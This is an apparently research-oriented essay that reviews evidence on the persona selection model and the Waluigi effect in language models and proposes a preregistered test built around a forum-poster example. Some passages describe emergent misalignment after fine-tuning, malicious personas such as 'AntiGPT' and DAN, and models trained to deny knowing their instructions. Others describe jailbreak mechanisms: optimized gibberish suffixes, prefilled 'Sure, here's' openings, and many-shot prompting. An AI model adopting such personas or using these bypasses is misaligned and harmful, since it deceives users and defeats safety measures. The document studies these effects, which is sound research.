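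Ji and colleagues also derive a theorem from data compression. It states that when new training data disturb a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data are a thousand times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. This could explain why a small amount of retraining undoes alignment. But with ten times as much alignment data, it would worsen only a hundred times as fast, so the theorem doesn't by itself predict that more heavily aligned models revert faster.

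The result also fits poorly with the simplest form of the persona selection model. If every training example added the same amount to the log-odds of a persona, 10,000 favorable examples would be harder to undo than 1,000. The additional examples might have had little effect because the model was already nearly certain of the persona. That would explain why they gave no extra protection, but not why they made the fall steeper.

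These experiments provide some of the best support for the strong version, but they don't include a model with no training in the desired trait. The smallest amount was 1,000 examples, so they compare more training with less and don't show whether a model with none would have turned negative sooner than any of the others. The second stage also trains the models directly on the opposite trait, which could push them past the pre-training distribution whether or not the first stage helped.

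In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model at successive points in its training. They trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. The loss was lower for later versions trained on earlier outputs in all 27 comparisons, though the closest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, this training moves a model back toward a less trained state, not toward the opposite trait.

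Emergent misalignment is also a reversal of good behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found, in more than a million replies, that it appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had learned most of the narrow task. Where misalignment couldn't be avoided without hurting performance on the task, stopping 75–87% of the way through fine-tuning still left the models aligned. The reversal supports the weak version. The late timing is a little surprising if a malicious persona is only one sign change away, because such a small change might be expected early.

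### Forbidden words and passwords

A model might need to represent something in order to suppress it, and that representation could make the suppressed behavior easier to elicit. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) looked for the parts of Llama 2 chat models responsible for suppression. It had the models complete statements, such as one about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, while forbidding the word "California". On average, forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one.

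The researchers divided the smallest model into 1,057 components, and about 35 of them accounted for the suppression. Some others made the forbidden word more likely. The researchers tentatively called these "Waluigi components".

The name overstates the result. Together, the components made the forbidden word far less likely. The ones that promoted it may only have limited how far its probability fell, for example to one in a thousand rather than one in a hundred thousand. The experiment also put the rule in the prompt and didn't compare models before and after training in a trait, so it can't show that training strengthened these components.

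In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether a model could reproduce text it had only learned to avoid. He trained Pythia-160M, a very small model, to avoid 2,560 random passwords after the word "regular". He then trained it to produce 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse". The remaining 5% also became about 13% more likely than chance after "reverse", although every training example containing them had discouraged the model from writing them.

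The model had no information about these passwords before training, so this is a small example of a suppressed output becoming easier to elicit. A commenter on the accompanying post, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, suggested that the model had learned "these are the things to avoid saying", and that this made the whole set easier to single out.

The effect was consistent over eight runs, but it appeared only in some models, and Roger had to keep half of the network fixed during part of the training. He also had to teach the model explicitly that "reverse" meant producing the avoided passwords. Roger writes that the work "does not provide evidence for" the Waluigi effect, which concerns behavior that models learned in pre-training.

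### Models with and without safety training

No direct, controlled test of the strong version seems to have been published. Such a test would train one copy of a model in a trait, leave another copy untrained, and compare how easily the opposite trait can be elicited from each. The closest experiment is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where OpenAI researchers gave the same harmful training to models with and without safety training. The models without safety training were "helpful-only", meaning they had been post-trained to answer requests but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. If safety training made malice easier to elicit, the safety-trained models should have become more misaligned than the helpful-only ones.

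In the first comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one with safety training and one helpful-only, on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models with 44 questions that might bring out malicious or unethical replies. Before fine-tuning, the helpful-only version gave such replies 7% of the time, though only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning, both versions were broadly misaligned, and safety training made no meaningful difference.

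In the second comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward two o3-mini reasoning models, one helpful-only and one safety-trained, for incorrect answers. The helpful-only model became substantially more misaligned, the opposite of what the strong version predicts. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own replies. A safety-trained model may produce fewer malicious replies for the training to reward.

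Both versions had learned to be helpful assistants, so the comparison tests only the effect of safety training. It can't rule out that training in helpfulness or accuracy makes their opposites easier to elicit. The helpful-only o3-mini also still refused some requests, so even the contrast in safety training was incomplete.

Some of the models' reasoning sounds like the Waluigi effect. When o3-mini was rewarded for incorrect advice, it more often mentioned alternatives to its ChatGPT persona before answering, including a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" and DAN. The name "AntiGPT" suggests that a model can find a persona by reversing the one it was trained in. But the "bad boy" example came from the helpful-only version, so a model can mention such a persona without safety training. DAN was a well-known jailbreak, so the model could have learned the name from text about it.

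Training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, so the bad personas weren't permanent either. Recovery should have been harder if the opposite persona were easy to enter and hard to leave, as Nardo's conjecture about conversations would suggest. But retraining changes the model's weights, so this doesn't show that a model would recover as easily within a conversation.

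The many-shot experiments compare models before and after ordinary post-training, and most of their results go against the strong version. Post-training raised the intercept of Anil and colleagues' curves and lowered the prior on bad behavior in Arora and colleagues' fits, so the opposite behavior was less likely at the start but could still be elicited.

The answer can depend on where a researcher sets the threshold. On Arora and colleagues' personality questions, the base model's fitted curve never rises above 63%. With a threshold of 50%, the post-trained model tends to be harder to move because of its lower prior, but with a threshold of 90%, only the post-trained model can reach it. This may just mean that post-training made the model better at answering yes/no questions consistently. A test with an equally rare but unrelated persona could check this.

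## What test could the persona account fail?

Persona inference can explain most experiments so far with some adjustment, such as giving later shots less weight, assuming a narrower persona, or supposing that a long run of bad advice looks like an attack. Each adjustment may be correct, but if researchers can choose one after seeing the result, no result can count against persona inference.

### Ways to fit any result

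The easiest way to adjust the persona account to fit a result is to choose the persona after seeing what the model did. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* (PSM) argued that PSM could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as well. The commenter reasoned that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained, so PSM would also have fitted a model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved well. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, estimating that about a sixth of the examples give every user full access to a file though nobody had asked for this. The co-author added that PSM requires only that malice become more common than it was before the training. The commenter conceded that PSM could less easily have explained the opposite result in the case of the archaic bird names.

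Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious and that they are ten times as likely as others to leave such a flaw. One flaw raises the probability of malice from 1% to 9%. This supports the author's claim, because the probability rises whatever the base rate, and a fall would have counted against PSM. But a second independent flaw would raise it to 50% and a third to 91%, and the training data contain far more than three. The author notes that broadly malicious behavior remains quite rare in these models. To explain that, PSM needs another persona to receive most of the probability, such as a careless programmer who always leaves flaws, and the post gives no prior for one.

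Adjusting free parameters can also explain away a failed prediction. In the forum example, the predicted crossover is 6.3 posts, but a crossover at 13 would fit a prior of one in a million, and a crossover at 40 would fit a square-root discount. *R²A* (2026) adds another quantity by dividing PSM into selecting a persona and realizing it in text. If a model writes insults in 30% of its replies, it may have selected a rude persona for 30% of them and portrayed it properly every time, or selected it for 60% and portrayed it properly in half of those. *R²A* calls this a functional decomposition that need not correspond to separate modules, so failing to find two such parts inside a model would not count against the decomposition.

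In the comments on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo concedes a deeper problem with simulator theory. One can split a model's predictions into weighted simulacra in more than one way, which makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". Nardo compares this to a problem in quantum mechanics, where different sets of basic states can be combined to give the same state, and mentions several potential solutions in an unpublished chapter.

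The problem remains even with only two sensible personas. Suppose half of a forum's threads come from a poster who is always polite and half from one who is always rude. Two moody posters could produce the same threads. Nora is polite on nine days out of ten and Max on one day out of ten, each writes half of the threads, and each finishes a thread within a day. Any given thread has the same probability under both descriptions. But after ten insults in a thread, the author is certainly the rude poster under the first description, while under the second it is Max with 90% probability and Nora with 10%. No amount of text from the model can determine which posterior is the real one.

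Marks and colleagues imagine developers training a model to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying version of Alice, who knows about events up to 2025. Or it could switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, so he honestly doesn't know. Both would give the same answer about the Olympics, but only Alice could answer a question about 2023 in the same message. A commenter suggested looking inside the model instead, by checking whether a detector trained on the Assistant's lies also responds to the switch. Both checks work only because each persona has traits besides the one it was introduced to explain.

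### The Assistant badly portrayed

According to Marks and colleagues, behavior extremely unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against PSM. They discuss several apparent cases and attribute them to a model portraying the Assistant badly.

One case is odd mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". The PSM paper compares these to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may be using the digits to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would count against PSM, because only then is the author doing something other than portraying the character.

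We can test whether a model miscounts the Rs because it doesn't know the answer. If it miscounted them as the Assistant but counted them correctly as a spelling-bee judge, it would know the answer. But a defender of PSM could then say that the model was deliberately portraying an Assistant who can't count. Evidence could refute either explanation on its own, but a defender who is free to switch between them never has to give up PSM.

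Self-contradiction is harder to explain. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues accept that people rarely do this. Their best guess is that the model has conflicting beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare this to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. If suspicion of a trick is the cause, the "No" should become rarer when a parent asks the same question about a six-year-old's homework. Without such a test, the explanation rules nothing out, because a consistent answer would also have fitted PSM.

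Marks and colleagues also discuss strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Zou and colleagues found such strings in 2023 through optimization. A user typing one seems unlikely to be evidence that the Assistant is more compliant. Marks and colleagues think the string exploits a bug that makes the reply begin with words like "Sure, here's", after which the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues to comply. They compare this to changing a character by getting the story's author drunk.

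The claim about the opening words can be tested. If it is right, supplying the same opening without the string should also produce compliance, and Marks and colleagues report that this is a common way to obtain harmful replies. The model should also continue to refuse if its reply begins with a refusal despite the string. But no result could count against calling the string's first effect a bug, because any departure from character could be called a bug.

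A coin-flip experiment bears on whether a model keeps speakers apart. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that ended just before the result of a coin flip. On heads, the user would ask the Assistant to solve a probability problem, and on tails, to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The user was speaking, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected how the model continued the message.

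They accept this as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model only predicts text. They suggest that the model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the Assistant's traits may leak into other speakers. The leakage explanation is the biggest problem for a test of persona inference, because if traits can leak between speakers without limit, a model that attributes Dana's traits to Lee has not failed the test.

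### What a loose model is good for

Marks and colleagues list as open questions what a persona is and which kinds of learning PSM rules out, but PSM can still be useful to researchers because some of its advice is specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions secret. According to PSM, training it to say that it doesn't know what they are should make it more willing to lie in general, while training it to say that it can't reveal them should not. A researcher could test this by training a model each way. Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text made the assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

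Descriptive persona talk needs even less support. In the comments on *I was wrong, simulator theory is real*, someone writing as an originator of simulator theory says that, for phenomena of this kind, the theory predicts nothing that conflicts with ordinary machine learning and might only help people reach correct predictions more efficiently. That is a good reason to keep the vocabulary, but correct predictions reached this way are not evidence of a mechanism.

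Researchers sometimes claim more support for PSM than their results provide. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports "direct empirical support" for PSM because classifiers detected emotion equally well in the activations of base models and their post-trained versions. Any account in which pre-training teaches models about emotion predicts this result. If post-training had created new representations of emotion, PSM could have accommodated them too, because it allows post-training to teach new things.

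*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. Marks and colleagues could agree, since they leave open how complete PSM is. *Role-playing vs self-modelling* is more useful for designing a test because it offers an alternative, in which the Assistant is not just one character among many. Unlike a model playing John F. Kennedy, a model playing the Assistant will encounter users, Python interpreters and memory files that fit the part. The Assistant might therefore resist contrary evidence for reasons unrelated to its prior, so a test of persona inference should start with ordinary characters such as Dana.

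### Earlier attempts

Predictions made in advance are not enough to test the persona account unless they specify a speaker. *Pre-registering a study* (2023) fixed its hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. The plan was to show GPT-3.5 between 0 and 10 false answers to questions such as whether apples are red or blue, then count its false answers to a new question. *Early results do LLMs complete false equations with false* had reported an earlier exploratory test, in which wrong sums had a weak and uneven effect. The author thought this fitted simulator theory poorly.

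The first data from the pre-registered study seemed to refute simulator theory as well. Then the author found a bug that had labeled the earlier false answers as system messages instead of assistant messages. With the labels corrected, false answers made further false answers more likely, and the author came to favor the theory.

But persona inference predicts a weak effect in the faulty version too, because false statements from someone else are weak evidence about the assistant. The bug changed the speaker but kept the answers the same. The faulty version was still a poor test, since models treat system messages as instructions. The study also measured the same behavior the examples showed, and its author accepts that several other theories explain the corrected data.

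*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave models complete and incomplete instructions from either of two speakers, Pragmatic Pia or Literal Lisa. When instructions were complete, the speaker made no difference to the models' ratings. When they were incomplete, ratings were lower for Lisa than for Pia, by 0.6 points for a GPT model, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. This shows that models can adjust to who is speaking, but the task was to interpret a partner's instructions, not to continue the partner's text.

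*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gave its hypothesis more opportunity to fail. The hypothesis is that a model playing a persona judges whether it wrote a text by comparing that persona with the Assistant. The researchers tested this on data they had left out of the fit and found that the result held across the model's layers. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

### A test, step by step

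The forum example can serve as a design, with curtness as the shown trait and keeping a lost wallet as the measured trait. Before running any model, researchers would measure in human text how often curt and polite posters say they would keep the wallet. In the example, rude posters say so 70% of the time and polite posters 10%, and rude posters are curt in 60% of their posts, compared with 20% for polite posters. Defining the personas by human text prevents researchers from splitting the model's output in a convenient way, and it fixes how strongly curtness indicates a rude persona. The researchers would also pick a trait unrelated to curtness, such as having a sister, which should not shift.

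The curt posts must not mention money, honesty or rudeness. *Whether, Not Which* took a similar precaution by testing for emotion with passages that contain no emotion keywords. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two models rewrite complaints in the voices of different personas and measured how an AI system's decisions changed. Persona effects shared by both sets of rewrites explained 1.6% of the variation in decisions among versions of the same complaint, while systematic differences between the rewriting models explained 47%. The study concerns the writer's persona, not the model's, but who writes the posts could affect the results here too, so the researchers should use at least two independently written sets.

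The next thing to vary is the speaker. In one version of the thread, Dana writes all ten curt posts. In the other, ten people write one each, with the same posts in the same order, and Dana writes the last. Dana then answers the question about the wallet in both versions. As a further check, Lee can answer instead of Dana after the thread that Dana wrote, so that only the final name differs.

The remaining conditions include controls for the rival explanations: neutral text of the same length, a moderator's request for short posts, and a base model. Ten ordinary posts by Dana provide contrary evidence. They come before the curt posts in half of the runs, because models often give too much weight to recent text.

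The table gives the share of "yes" answers about the wallet, starting from 10%. Every row except the last is for a post-trained model. The figures assume a prior of 1 in 1,000 on the rude persona and no discount on later posts.

| Condition | Persona inference | Copying | Task rule | Fading instructions | Implied request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana writes ten curt posts | 69% | 10% | Rises if the rule is broad | Rises | Rises if the part includes the trait |
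| Ten people write them | About 10% | 10% | Same as with Dana alone | Same as with Dana alone | About 10% if the model is playing Dana |
| Neutral text of the same length | 10% | 10% | 10% | Same as with curt posts | 10% |
| Dana writes them after the moderator's request | Near 10% | 10% | Same as without the request | Same as without the request | Rises if the model imitates their manner |
| Dana writes ten curt and ten ordinary posts | 13% | 10% | Falls back | Stays high | Falls back |
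| Dana writes ten curt posts, base model | Rises | 10% | Rises if the rule is broad | 10% | 10% |

No rival account makes the same predictions as persona inference in every row. A broad task rule comes close, but unlike persona inference, it predicts the same answer whether one person or ten wrote the posts.

The researchers would then run half of the threads and measure only how often Dana's next post is curt. They would use this rate to estimate the model's prior on a rude Dana and any discount on later posts. With those values fixed, they would publish the predicted crossover for the wallet question, the point where the rate is halfway between 10% and 70% (6.3 posts in the example). They would run the other half and ask about the wallet only after publishing this prediction. The two halves should use different wordings, since predicting a result from near-identical prompts is too easy.

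The researchers should also check that their prediction beats a meaningless one. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which tests whether persona effects carry over from one setting to another, includes permutation and noise controls. The researchers could shuffle which human posters count as curt, recalculate the expected shift, and confirm that the shuffled version predicts the model's answers less well.

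The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that matters. Near the crossover, the predicted rate is 51% after seven posts and 62% after eight, so the test should be able to tell 50% from 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

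runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. *Pre-registering a study* planned 100 runs per condition, which would detect the same difference only about 30% of the time.

The formula assumes independent runs. If the 385 runs used only ten wordings, and results from the same wording had a correlation of 0.1, they would be only as precise as about 81 independent runs. With 385 independent runs near the crossover, sampling error would shift the measured crossover by about 0.3 posts in either direction. The researchers could allow a margin of one post for uncertainty in the fitted values. A crossover at ten posts would then count as a failed prediction, even if a curve with new parameters fitted it perfectly.

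### What would count as failure

The clearest evidence against persona inference would be a wallet rate that rises equally whether Dana or ten different people wrote the curt posts, because the model would then be responding to the whole thread rather than to a speaker. This comparison needs few runs, since the predicted rates after seven posts are 51% if Dana wrote them all and about 10% if different people did. Some carryover from one speaker to another is reasonable, as people in the same thread may resemble one another. Researchers should measure that resemblance in human text beforehand and count any larger carryover as a failure, so that it can't be explained afterwards as leakage.

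If the model learned to write Dana's posts curtly but its answer about the wallet did not change, that would also count against persona inference. A defender might reply that the model portrayed Dana badly. To test this, the researchers should ask the model separately how likely someone who writes such posts is to keep a wallet. If its answer doesn't link the two traits, the trial is uninformative. If it does link them, the defender can't blame missing information for the unchanged answer the model gave as Dana.

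A failure would count against PSM's claim that the prompt further narrows the choice of persona after training, at least for the models tested. PSM also claims that training selects a persona, and a failure would not refute that. Researchers could test that claim with the same design by training models on the curt posts instead of putting them in the prompt.
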